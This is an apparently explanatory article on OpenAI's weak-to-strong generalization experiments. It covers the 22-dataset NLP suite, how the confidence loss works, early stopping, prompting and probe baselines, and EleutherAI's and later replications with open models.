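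The student may stop training sooner because the team uses early stopping, which ends training based on how often the student's answers match the weak labels on the validation set. This requires no true labels, so people supervising a superhuman model could do the same. However, the method favors a student that agrees with its supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong, so it can miss the point at which the student is most accurate.

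The other two settings in the paper don't use early stopping. Chess models train for five epochs, and reward models train for one, in batches of 220. These choices could explain some of the difference in results between the settings. The paper is unclear about whether the NLP setting always uses early stopping. Burns and colleagues analyze how often students copy their supervisors' errors, including on the NLP tasks, and describe those students as trained without early stopping. They may have used separate training runs for that analysis.

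The released code is a reimplementation for openly available models. Burns and colleagues warn that it doesn't use exactly the same settings as the paper, but report "qualitatively similar results" when the gap in model size is large and they use several random seeds. Some of the differences are substantial:

| Step | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question | One answer per question, usually right or wrong by coin flip |
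| Balancing | Cuts any class above 55% | None, so about 62% of BoolQ's test answers are "yes" |
| Amount of data | Not reported | Up to 20,000 training examples by default, before the split |
| Split into halves | Keeps related items together | Random |
| Starting weights of the head | Those of the tokens "0" and "1" | Zero, so p starts at 0.5 for every item |
| Early stopping | Based on weak labels | None |
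| Epochs and batch size | 2 and 32 | 2 and 32 |

In the code, a SciQ item contains the question and an answer but not the supporting passage. This makes it more likely that the paper's experiments also left out the passage, but the code differs from those experiments in other ways, so this isn't certain.

### Why the scores differ from published ones

In an ordinary multiple-choice test, a model can compare the answers and choose the best one. In the converted version it sees one answer at a time and has to accept or reject it. The two tests can give very different results, as two imaginary models show. Each gives the following probabilities that an answer to the photosynthesis question is correct:

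| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Oxygen | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Nitrogen | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Helium | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Four-way question | Right | Wrong |
| Expected accuracy on the two converted items | 50% | 83% |

Model A ranks carbon dioxide first and gets the four-way question right. But it gives every answer a probability below 0.5, so in the converted version it rejects both answers and gets one of the two items wrong. Model B ranks oxygen first and gets the four-way question wrong. In the converted version it correctly accepts carbon dioxide and makes a mistake only if oxygen is the wrong answer kept in the dataset. If that answer is chosen at random, this happens one time in three, so Model B's average accuracy is 83%.

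The yes-or-no format also changes the accuracy expected from guessing. A HellaSwag accuracy of 48% is far above chance on the original four-way questions but slightly below chance on OpenAI's version. Accuracies from the suite therefore can't be compared with published multiple-choice accuracies, even for the same model and questions.

Some questions also lose information in the conversion. A PIQA item offers two ways of doing something, and if both would work, the correct one may be the better of the two. A model given only the worse method could reasonably label it correct.

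The answer "none of the above", which is sometimes correct in CosmosQA, is a more extreme case because nobody can judge it without seeing the other answers. When it is correct, the released code always shows one of the wrong answers instead. The code can still show it as a wrong answer to other questions, so a model can learn to reject it every time without reading the passage. The paper doesn't explain how the original experiments handled these cases.

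Accuracies from two studies may not be comparable even if both use converted datasets. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same conversion of a question with k answers into k items. If a study keeps all of these items without balancing them, three-quarters of the items in a four-option dataset have the label 0, and a model can score 75% by labeling every item 0. An accuracy of 80% would then be only 5 points better than that strategy, whereas on a balanced test set it would be 30 points above chance.

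### Tuned and held-out datasets

Hyperparameters are training settings that researchers choose, such as how much each batch changes the model's weights. Burns and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so they did no tuning on GPT-4 or the other 14 datasets. In a footnote, however, they give the held-out share as "about half" of the NLP tasks, which would be around 11. They repeat this in the conference version. They may have used a few datasets for early experiments but not for tuning, or "about half" may just be a loose description of 14 out of 22.

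The eight datasets are numbers 5 to 12 in the paper's plots. For "confidentiality", the plots replace the dataset names with numbers in a random order. Readers can compare the results for numbers 5 to 12 with the rest but can't tell which datasets these are.

Holding out data protects against a common way of overestimating a method. If researchers try many settings and keep the one with the best scores, part of the improvement may come from luck or from peculiarities of the datasets they used. This is much less likely if the improvement also appears on datasets and a model that they didn't use to choose the settings. The protection matters more for the confidence loss than for naive finetuning, because the confidence loss has additional settings, such as the weight of the added term, which rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The appendix doesn't explain how the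 team chose 0.75 without testing it on GPT-4, the largest student, though they may have extrapolated from the next-largest models.

The paper's headline medians cover all 22 datasets, including the eight that the team used for tuning. The 14 held-out datasets may also be very similar to those eight. For example, some of the four ETHICS datasets could be among the eight and others among the 14. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this because the names are hidden.

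Tuning also requires true labels, even when some datasets are held out. People supervising a superhuman model would have to tune their methods on tasks where they could check the answers, and hope that the same settings worked on tasks where they couldn't.

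## What did OpenAI find across the 22 datasets?

With naive finetuning, the strong students almost always became more accurate than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues tried many pairs of models, and the supervisors' pretraining compute ranged from about a ten-millionth to a tenth of GPT-4's. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even when the student was many orders of magnitude larger than the supervisor. For the largest students, it was often above 50%.

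On the NLP tasks, PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. A larger student normally has a higher ceiling, so it has to gain more points over its supervisor just to match a smaller student's PGR. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, a medium-sized student with a ceiling of 75% reaches a PGR of 40% by scoring 66%. A large student with a ceiling of 90% has to score 72% to reach the same PGR, which means gaining twice as many points from the same labels.

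In chess, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and fell as the student model got larger, though it could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modeling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

### Medians across tasks

The NLP figures above are medians. For each pair of models, Burns and colleagues calculate PGR on all 22 datasets and report the average of the 11th and 12th ranked values. A median of 50% could mean that every dataset had a PGR near 50%, or that 11 datasets had 0% and the other 11 had 100%. Similarly, a positive median doesn't show that the student beat its supervisor on every dataset.

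The paper's accuracy curves also show medians. The dataset with the median accuracy may not be the one with the median PGR, so calculating PGR from the median accuracies may give a different value from the published median.

The paper also gives two figures for what looks like the same result. The introduction says that GPT-4 typically recovers "about half" of the gap when it trains on labels from a GPT-2-level model. In the results section, the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and the largest student is about 25%. Both figures could be right if the GPT-2-level model is larger than the smallest supervisor, but the paper doesn't define "GPT-2-level" as a fraction of GPT-4's compute. The conference version has the same two figures. The 25% figure is the better starting point for judging how much the confidence loss helps, because the paper reports results with and without the loss for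 that pair of models.

### How the confidence loss works

Naive finetuning rewards the student for matching the weak labels even when they are wrong. The confidence loss also rewards it for sticking to its own answers. On one example x, the loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f(x) is the student's probability that the label is 1.
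- f_w(x) is the weak label, which is the supervisor's probability that the label is 1.
- f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction, rounded to a plain 0 or 1. It is 1 if f(x) is greater than the threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- t is the threshold, which the training program resets for each batch so that exactly half of the examples are above it.
- α is the weight on the student's own prediction, between 0 and 1.
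- CE(p, q) is the cross-entropy loss from naive finetuning, where p is the student's probability and q is the target.

The weight α starts at 0, so training begins as naive finetuning. It rises linearly over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, then stays there. For a dataset the size of SciQ, with about 730 training steps, the rise would take about 146 steps.

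Burns and colleagues point out that the two terms can be combined into one. The loss is the same as ordinary cross-entropy with a new target,

(1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x)

which is a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's rounded answer. This form makes it easier to follow what happens to a single example.

Take the item that pairs the photosynthesis question with "oxygen", which is a wrong answer. Suppose that the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3. The batch has 32 items, and the 16 that the student considers most likely to be correct count as 1. If the threshold in this batch is 0.45, the oxygen item counts as 0. (An item at 0.48 would count as 1, even though the student thinks it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.) The target is then (1 − α) · 0.6. If the student's own probability stayed at 0.3, the target would change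 during training as follows:

| Point in training | α | Target | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.60 | Raises its probability toward the supervisor's |
| After about 13% | 0.50 | 0.30 | None |
| From 20% onward | 0.75 | 0.15 | Lowers its probability, away from the supervisor's |

With α at its maximum of 0.75, the loss on this item is 0.25 × 0.865 + 0.75 × 0.357, or about 0.48. For a smaller student, α would stop at 0.5, and training on this item would not move the student's prediction in either direction.

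With α at 0.75, the target is at least 0.75 for any item that the student counts as correct and at most 0.25 for any item that it counts as wrong. Even a fully confident supervisor cannot move the target to the other side of 0.5. The weak labels still influence training because they dominate early on and because the target is more extreme when supervisor and student agree. The slow start is important because the student's answers are not yet adapted to the task at the very beginning, and rewarding it for keeping them would mostly reinforce guesses.

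The threshold also prevents the added term from rewarding a student that answers "yes" to everything. Such a student would agree with itself perfectly, but the threshold forces half of each batch to count as 0. This adds some error, since a random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 correct items. If it contains 19, at least three of them must count as 0.

The loss reinforces the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If the student gives the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", a probability of 0.4 and the supervisor gives it 0.8, the student's probability falls below the threshold. At full weight, the target is then 0.2, so the student becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The method should therefore help when the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor, which is more likely when the student is much more capable.

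### What the confidence loss achieved

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 90%, that would raise the student's score from 67.5% to 84%. Burns and colleagues report dramatic improvements on most of the datasets. On many, the student recovered nearly all of the gap, even with the smallest supervisors.

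The paper's abstract describes the result as "close to GPT-3.5-level performance on NLP tasks". This presumably means that the student was about as accurate as a model of GPT-3.5's ability trained on true labels. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues write that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities". That overstates the evidence, which comes from these yes-or-no tasks and depends on the confidence loss. The same team recovered far less in reward modeling.

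The loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning with smaller students. It also had little effect or reduced accuracy on some datasets when the supervisor and student were close in size. EleutherAI similarly points out that if GPT-4 has around 2 trillion parameters, OpenAI's plot shows no large effect in the part that corresponds to a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. Most researchers outside the big AI companies work with models in roughly this range.

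Later results with openly available models also suggest that the confidence loss can hurt when the gap is small. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares several methods on text classification, using test data that differs from the training data. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion one, the gap was only four points. Naive finetuning had a PGR of 10.9%, compared with 0.5% for the confidence loss. With a pair of Qwen models, the figures were 30.4% and 17.6%. This is modest evidence, because the differences amount to only about half a point of accuracy and the change of test data makes the experiment different from OpenAI's. Still, the confidence loss did not produce the large improvement that OpenAI found with GPT-4.

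The loss also failed to help on datasets with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones even when they train on true labels. Burns and colleagues don't explain why, but the worked example suggests it may be because the method relies on the student's own answers being good, and on these datasets the largest students give worse answers than some smaller ones.

Some later studies train students with the confidence loss by default. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) does this, following OpenAI's setup on NLP datasets with newer models. Comparing results between papers requires checking which loss each one used, since the choice of loss can matter more than the choice of models.

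### How much did the datasets differ?

The paper plots accuracy against student size for each of the 22 datasets but identifies the datasets only by number. It gives no table of accuracies by dataset, and it describes how many datasets the loss helped or hurt on only as "most", "many" or "some".

The plot scales in the conference version by Burns and colleagues give a rough idea of how accuracy differed between datasets. In 19 of the 22 plots, the accuracy axis starts at 60% or lower, so the weakest models were not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Several of these axes extend to 90% or 95%, but one stops at 70%, which suggests that even the best models got close to a third of the questions wrong. Two other axes start much higher, with one covering 80% to 90% and the other 84% to 98%.

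PGR is much noisier on the datasets with narrow ranges, but the median counts them the same as the others.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues mention average PGRs of around 20% for naive finetuning and 80% for the confidence loss, close to the medians of 25% and nearly 80%. With a median of 80%, ten of the 22 datasets could still have a PGR of zero, but the average could then be 80% only if many of the others were well above 100%. The confidence loss therefore seems likely to have worked on a large majority of the tasks, although the paper doesn't make clear which tasks and model sizes the averages cover.

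The missing names make several questions impossible to answer from the paper:

- **Which kinds of task benefit?** The ethics datasets could have the highest PGRs or the lowest. The same is true of reading comprehension, grammar and every other group.
- **Are some results a product of poor data?** If many of the true labels in a dataset are wrong, as is probably the case for Twitter Sentiment, its ceiling will be low however capable the model is. Readers can see low ceilings in the plots but can't connect them to what is known about each dataset.
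- **Has a replication succeeded?** Someone who reruns the experiment on BoolQ can't compare the result with OpenAI's result on BoolQ. They can only compare medians, and for that they need to run all 22 datasets. If their median is different, they can't tell whether one group of tasks is responsible or whether all of them moved.

Each dataset has the same number in every plot, so a reader can follow dataset 9, for example, from the main results to the experiments on overfitting. Accuracy ranges are a poor way to identify the datasets, because many of the ranges are similar and nobody outside OpenAI could check a guess.

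Burns and colleagues say they hid the dataset names for confidentiality, but don't explain what needed to be confidential. The datasets are public, so the concern may have been the models. Curves labeled with dataset names would have shown how accurate GPT-4 and smaller related models were on 22 known benchmarks after finetuning.

The paper's main text shows individual results for one NLP task, in the opening chart, and for a sample of datasets used to illustrate the confidence loss. The team calls both "representative" but doesn't explain how it selected them.

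### Overfitting to the weak labels

When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell, sometimes well before the student had seen every training example once. The student had learned patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and applied them to new questions. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular examples after seeing them repeatedly.

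Burns and colleagues measured the cost by comparing three stopping points:

1. the end of training;
2. the point at which the student agreed best with the weak labels on the validation set;
3. the point at which the student was most accurate on the true test labels.

Stopping training at the most accurate point gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop, which requires no true labels, raised PGR by only about 5 points, a third of the possible improvement. If the ceiling's accuracy is 20 points above the supervisor's, a 15-point gain in PGR equals three points of accuracy.

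The paper calls it "cheating" to choose the stopping point with true labels. The experiment shows how much a better stopping rule could gain, though the paper acknowledges in a footnote that this may be a slight overestimate. Accuracy varies randomly from one measurement to the next, so the best of many measurements on the test set tends to be a lucky one.

The confidence loss reduced the problem considerably. For large gaps, using the true labels instead of the weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points with naive finetuning, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss. This fits how the loss works, because once α has reached its maximum, a weak label that contradicts the student no longer sets the direction of training on that example, so there is less to gain from better-timed stopping.

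### Could the strong model already do the tasks?

A high PGR is less impressive if the student would have given the right answers without any training. To test this, Burns and colleagues tried prompting, which guides a model through its input text without changing its weights. They used seven tasks: CosmosQA, QuAIL, SciQ, Social IQa, and the Justice, Deontology and Virtue parts of ETHICS. The paper names no other tasks in connection with a multi-dataset experiment, and it reports the results as averages over all seven.

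In zero-shot prompting, the model received the question and a short instruction, such as "respond with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not." In 5-shot prompting, it also received five labeled examples.

Zero-shot and 5-shot prompting both had poor accuracy at most model sizes but improved sharply for larger models. For the largest models, 5-shot prompting with true labels was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science or ethics, so the largest models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed. Burns and colleagues conclude that this knowledge was fairly easy to elicit.

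OpenAI then gave the five examples weak labels instead of true ones. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, two of the five labels will be wrong on average. Accuracy was lower than with true labels, and it improved with better supervisors. Small students did worse with this method than with naive finetuning, but the largest did about as well or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss was generally the best of the weakly supervised methods.

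For a model the size of GPT-4, the 25% median PGR of naive finetuning partly reflects the method's poor performance, since a short prompt with a few unreliable labels can match or beat it on average over these seven tasks. Some of the improvement from the confidence loss may also come from protecting abilities that are already easy to use, rather than from bringing out hidden ones. The comparison would be more informative if the paper reported PGRs for prompting on each dataset.

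Burns and colleagues think the models probably saw similar questions during pretraining, such as simple science questions like those in SciQ, and suspect that this helps prompting more than finetuning. They didn't test the idea, so it is unclear how well prompting would do on tasks that were new to the model.

### Linear probes

Another set of experiments used linear probes to look for the right answers in the model's internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations without changing the model. If a probe does well, the activations already contain the information needed for the task in an easily readable form. Burns and colleagues used the activations just before the model's final layer and averaged the results over some of the NLP datasets, without saying which ones.

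| What they trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe on the base model, using true labels | 72% |
| The whole model on weak labels, then a probe using true labels | 78% |
| The whole model on true labels | 82% |

The ten-point difference between the first and last rows means that the base model's activations don't contain the answers in a fully linear form, so finetuning on true labels has to rearrange the activations. More surprisingly, the middle row shows that training on the supervisor's flawed labels made the correct answers easier for a probe to find and closed 60% of the gap.

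The probe in the middle row was also noticeably more accurate than the naively finetuned student's own answers. So in some cases the student's activations contain enough information for a simple classifier to get the right answer, but the student's output layer, which learned from the weak labels, gives the wrong one.

The probe needs true labels, so this isn't yet a usable method. Burns and colleagues suggest first finetuning on weak labels, to make the task more linear, and then looking for a probe that works without true labels, but they didn't try this in the paper.

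OpenAI also repeated the basic weak-to-strong experiment using probes instead of finetuning for both the supervisor and the student. The pattern was similar, though accuracy was lower. Because probes are much faster to train, the team used them to try out ideas, and both the confidence loss and bootstrapping first showed promise in these probe experiments.

### Bootstrapping and other methods

In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger model instead of directly for the final student. The larger model then labels data for an even larger one, and so on up to the final student. In chess, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and found a clear improvement, especially for the largest students.

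In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the NLP tasks. The results of naive finetuning suggest why it helped more in chess. There, PGR was high when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor and low when it was much larger, so bootstrapping through intermediate sizes avoided the worst case. On the NLP tasks, PGR didn't fall as the student grew, so there was little to gain from smaller steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* also found almost the same PGR for bootstrapping as for naive finetuning: 10.6% against 10.9% for the Llama models, and 32.6% against 30.4% for the Qwen models.

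The team also tried training the student only on the weak labels the supervisor was most confident in, keeping the top 5% to 20% in each class. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, probably because discarding at least 80% of the data helps only when many of the labels are wrong.

Most other methods failed to improve on naive finetuning. They included:

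- stronger weight decay and dropout, two common ways of preventing overfitting;
- LoRA, which restricts finetuning to a small set of changes to the weights;
- training a probe first and then finetuning the whole model;
- averaging the model's weights over the course of training;
- a loss function designed for noisy labels;
- having the student rephrase each question and rewarding it for giving consistent answers, which the team tried on only some of the datasets.

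These tests were preliminary, and Burns and colleagues caution that some of the methods might work with better tuning. Still, the failures make it seem less likely that the confidence loss was just one of many techniques that would have worked. Several of the methods limit how far or how freely the student can change during training. The confidence loss instead changes the training target by allowing the student's own answer to outweigh the label.

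A final group of experiments trained students on true labels for easy questions only, instead of weak labels. This imitates a supervisor who is reliable on easy questions and leaves the hard ones unlabeled. Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it correctly, provided that all larger models could too. They kept the number of training examples constant and tested the students on questions of every difficulty.

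Models trained only on easy questions were generally less accurate than models whose training data included harder ones, even when every label was right. Small models did not benefit from questions that were too hard for them. Large models often did well after training on easy questions alone.

The team also had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions to judge their difficulty, as a rough substitute for human judgment. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% by this measure did very well, but the ratings may have been unreliable. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model. Unreliable ratings would have put hard questions in the "easy" training sets too, which could explain some of the students' success.

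## What happened when others ran the suite on open models?

In 2024, EleutherAI repeated OpenAI's experiment with two models that anyone can download. The supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion. The student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference.

### How the replication differed from OpenAI's experiment

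EleutherAI kept the three-model design but changed much of the training and scoring:

| Step | OpenAI's paper | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | All of the model's weights | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Epochs | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
| Student's loss | Naive finetuning, with the confidence loss as a separate experiment | Confidence loss by default, with α = 0.5 |
| Threshold in the confidence loss | Splits each batch in half | Median of the latest 32 predictions |
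| Early stopping | Accuracy on the weak labels | ROC AUC on the weak labels |
| Final score | Accuracy | ROC AUC |

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, a rank-8 correction replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. OpenAI had tried LoRA without improving on naive finetuning, so training fewer numbers probably doesn't explain the student's success.

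ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two positive examples, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two negative ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, it misclassifies one positive example, so its accuracy is 75%. Its ROC AUC is still 1, because both positive examples rank above both negative ones.

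PGR computed from ROC AUC measures something different from PGR computed from accuracy. A student that ranks examples exactly as its supervisor does but uses a better cutoff will have higher accuracy and the same ROC AUC. EleutherAI's PGRs therefore wouldn't be directly comparable with OpenAI's medians even if the models were the same.

### From 22 datasets to 21

EleutherAI started with all 22 datasets in the suite, ran SciQ both with and without its supporting passage, and added two more datasets, for a total of 25. The two additions were almost certainly Amazon Polarity, a set of positive and negative product reviews, and Anthropic HH. Both came with OpenAI's released code, and a later study that took its 19 datasets from EleutherAI included no others from outside the suite.

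EleutherAI excluded four of the 25 datasets because they were saturated. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling all had a ROC AUC above 0.999 on them, which left no gap to recover. The remaining 21 are 18 datasets from the suite, the second copy of SciQ and the two additions.

The excluded datasets were OpenBookQA and three of the four ETHICS datasets. The three were probably Justice, Deontology and Virtue, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* builds on EleutherAI's setup and kept Utilitarianism.

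### Were the saturated datasets really that easy?

A model with half a billion parameters is very unlikely to have mastered these four tasks. OpenBookQA, which is designed to require outside knowledge, was saturated, but SciQ was not, even in the version that includes a supporting passage.

OpenAI's plots also make this unlikely. At least 21 of the 22 accuracy axes start at 84% or lower. Unless those axes start well below the lowest scores, OpenAI's weakest models made many mistakes on at least three of the four datasets. Some of those models were probably weaker than Qwen1.5 0.5B, but that seems unlikely to explain a near-perfect score.

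Errors in the test labels are another reason for doubt. Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels in each class is wrong, and that a model ranks every truly positive example above every truly negative one. Take a random pair of examples, one labeled positive and the other negative:

- With probability (1 − ε)², both labels are right, and the model ranks the pair as the labels require.
- With probability 2ε(1 − ε), one label is wrong. The two examples then belong to the same true class, so the model has about a 50% chance of ranking them as the labels require.
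- With probability ε², both labels are wrong, and the model's ranking counts as a mistake.

The expected ROC AUC is (1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε), which simplifies to 1 − ε. A score above 0.999 would therefore require fewer than one wrong label in 1,000, unless the model had also learned to predict the labelers' mistakes. Few crowdsourced datasets are that clean, and many ETHICS labels are open to dispute.

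The most likely explanation is a fault in how the replication prepared the data. The models' input text may have revealed the label, for example through a formatting difference between right and wrong answers. The same examples may also have appeared in both the training and test data. EleutherAI doesn't give a cause, and it remains unknown. Because the code is public, someone could check by reading a few dozen formatted examples and training a simple classifier that only counts words. If that classifier also scored above 0.999, the text would almost certainly be revealing the labels.

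Dropping the four datasets was the right choice whatever the cause, but it leaves only one ethics dataset among the 21. The replication therefore provides very little evidence about moral judgments.

### A gain on every remaining dataset

PGR was positive on all 21 datasets. If the student were no better than its supervisor and each dataset were an independent coin flip, the probability of this result would be about one in two million. SciQ appears twice, so the datasets aren't fully independent, but chance is still a very poor explanation.

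However, a positive PGR can be very small, and EleutherAI doesn't report a median. It notes that results varied widely between datasets. These results are good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization is common across these tasks, at least for this pair of models, but not that the effect is large.

Unlike OpenAI's models, these two were also pretrained on different text from each other, so some of the student's advantage may come from Llama 3's pretraining data rather than its size.

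### Did the confidence loss help?

Because the confidence loss was EleutherAI's default, the team also trained students with plain cross-entropy for comparison. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI checked this result with two one-sided tests:

- A paired t-test, which uses the average difference between the two losses, gave p = .135.
- A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and so gives less weight to extreme values, gave p = .079.

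A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favorable if the confidence loss made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below .05, so EleutherAI describes the evidence for a benefit as weak.

The confidence loss's wins on 16 of 21 datasets look more convincing by themselves than EleutherAI's test results. If each loss function had an equal chance of winning on each dataset, the confidence loss would win on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. EleutherAI's tests give weaker results because they take the size of each difference into account. On the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse, the differences must have been large compared with many of those on the 16 it won.

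One possible reason is that the confidence loss also reinforces the student's mistakes, which could hurt performance considerably on a few datasets. Another is noise. EleutherAI plots this comparison using PGR, and if the tests also used PGR, a dataset with a narrow gap could produce a large difference by chance.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, reports another test with the same two models. Mallen and Belrose train the student on weak labels first and then on true labels. They set an imaginary budget, in which a true label costs $1 and a weak label costs $0.10, and look for the best way to divide it. The table shows the student's best accuracy at each budget, averaged over HellaSwag, Social IQa and CosmosQA.

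| Budget | Plain finetuning | With the confidence loss | With two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 59% | 63% |
| $65 | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| $257 | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 86% | 88% |

The confidence loss never came out ahead, but the one-point differences are probably noise. In the last row, with a budget of $4,097, the best choice was to buy no weak labels. The student then skipped the weak stage, the only stage that uses the confidence loss, so the first two methods were identical. Their results still differed by a point, presumably because of random variation between runs.

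### Why this doesn't contradict OpenAI

OpenAI's large improvement came from pairing its smallest supervisor with its largest student. To place its own models on OpenAI's scale, EleutherAI assumes that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training text grows in proportion to model size. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it would grow with the square of the parameter count.

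On these assumptions, Qwen1.5 0.5B corresponds to (0.5 / 2,000)², or about 1/16,000,000 of GPT-4's compute, and Llama 3 8B to (8 / 2,000)², or 1/62,500. The student has 256 times the compute of its supervisor, while OpenAI's largest student had roughly ten million times the compute of its smallest supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw no benefit from the loss with smaller students, so a weak or absent effect in EleutherAI's experiment is unsurprising.

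The conversion is very rough, though. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 160 billion for a model of this size. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 15 trillion, over 90 times as many. The student therefore probably belongs higher on OpenAI's scale than calculated, perhaps in a range where the confidence loss begins to help. EleutherAI's result is compatible with OpenAI's but doesn't confirm it. A real test would need a much larger student, preferably from the same family as the supervisor.

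### Other attempts to improve the student

EleutherAI based its other experiments on a comparison with Bayesian statistics, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and a prior, or what seemed likely before seeing the evidence. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth. The student can still arrive at the truth if pretraining gave it a strong enough prior favoring the truth, so methods that keep it closer to its prior might improve its answers.

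Once a student is more accurate than its supervisor, its predictions make better training labels. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 on the new labels, and then repeated the process. A copy that imitated its labels perfectly should do no worse than the student that produced them. In practice, performance didn't consistently improve. EleutherAI also notes that many repetitions could lead the student to settle on whatever pattern is most natural for it to learn, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

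Neither the entropy loss nor the confidence-window loss was convincingly better than cross-entropy. The entropy loss is similar to the confidence loss, but it uses the student's own probability without rounding it to 0 or 1, so it penalizes the student for being unsure. Before weighting, the added term is 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.33 for a prediction of 0.9. The confidence-window loss skips any example on which the student is already more confident than the supervisor typically is. For instance, if the median weak label is 0.3 away from 0.5, a student that gives an answer a probability of 0.9 doesn't train on that example.

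EleutherAI trained two kinds of probe, or simple classifier, on the weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 before any finetuning. One was logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The other was k-nearest neighbors, which classifies an example according to the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. If the supervisor mislabels one example but gets most of the similar ones right, their labels can outweigh the error.

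EleutherAI used the probes in three ways: to answer the test questions directly, to produce new labels for training the student, and to remove the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label. It also tried TopoFilter, an existing method for filtering noisy labels. All of these performed poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, though the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets. Changing the layer, the number of neighbors or the strength of the regression penalty didn't clearly improve the results.

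EleutherAI suggests, based on these failures, that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model "knows" about the tasks. The budget experiment gives some reason to doubt this. With $65, both plain finetuning and the two-example prompt did best by spending all the money on 650 weak labels. Adding the two examples, which were also weakly labeled, raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, so plain finetuning had left some of the student's ability unused. The advantage was smaller or absent at higher budgets, where most students also trained on true labels. Prompting might therefore add little when weak labels are plentiful, as they were for most datasets in EleutherAI's replication.

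### A rerun with linear probes

Few other studies have used more than ten of the suite's datasets. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), for example, used four datasets, three from the suite. The main exception besides *Great Models Think Alike* is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, by Changho Shin, John Cooper and Frederic Sala. It used EleutherAI's two models and 19 of EleutherAI's datasets, including 17 from the suite. It left out the suite's other five datasets, OpenBookQA and all four parts of ETHICS, so its results can't settle what happened with the saturated datasets.

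Shin and colleagues trained linear probes instead of finetuning the models because OpenAI had gotten similar results with both approaches. They repeated their experiments 20 times with different random seeds.

Shin and colleagues wanted to find out which training examples help the student. They looked for examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. They then varied the share of these examples in the student's training data from 0% to 100%. The student's advantage over its supervisor generally grew with this share. On some datasets the student came close to the ceiling, and on others it stayed near the supervisor's accuracy or failed to generalize well.

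This doesn't conflict with EleutherAI's 21 positive results, because the students in these controlled experiments trained on only part of the weakly labeled data. On HellaSwag, for example, they used about 1,500 of the 5,000 available examples. The number of examples used ranged from about 350 for QuaRTz to nearly 2,400 for CosmosQA, which may explain some of the variation in results.

Shin and colleagues took their data limits from the default settings in EleutherAI's code, so their study also suggests the scale of EleutherAI's replication. They used at most 5,000 examples to train the supervisor and 5,000 to train the student. QuaRTz had only 833 for each. If the replication used the same limits, its largest training sets were about six times the size of its smallest, compared with a 400-fold range in the original datasets.

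## Why do some datasets gain more from weak supervision than others?

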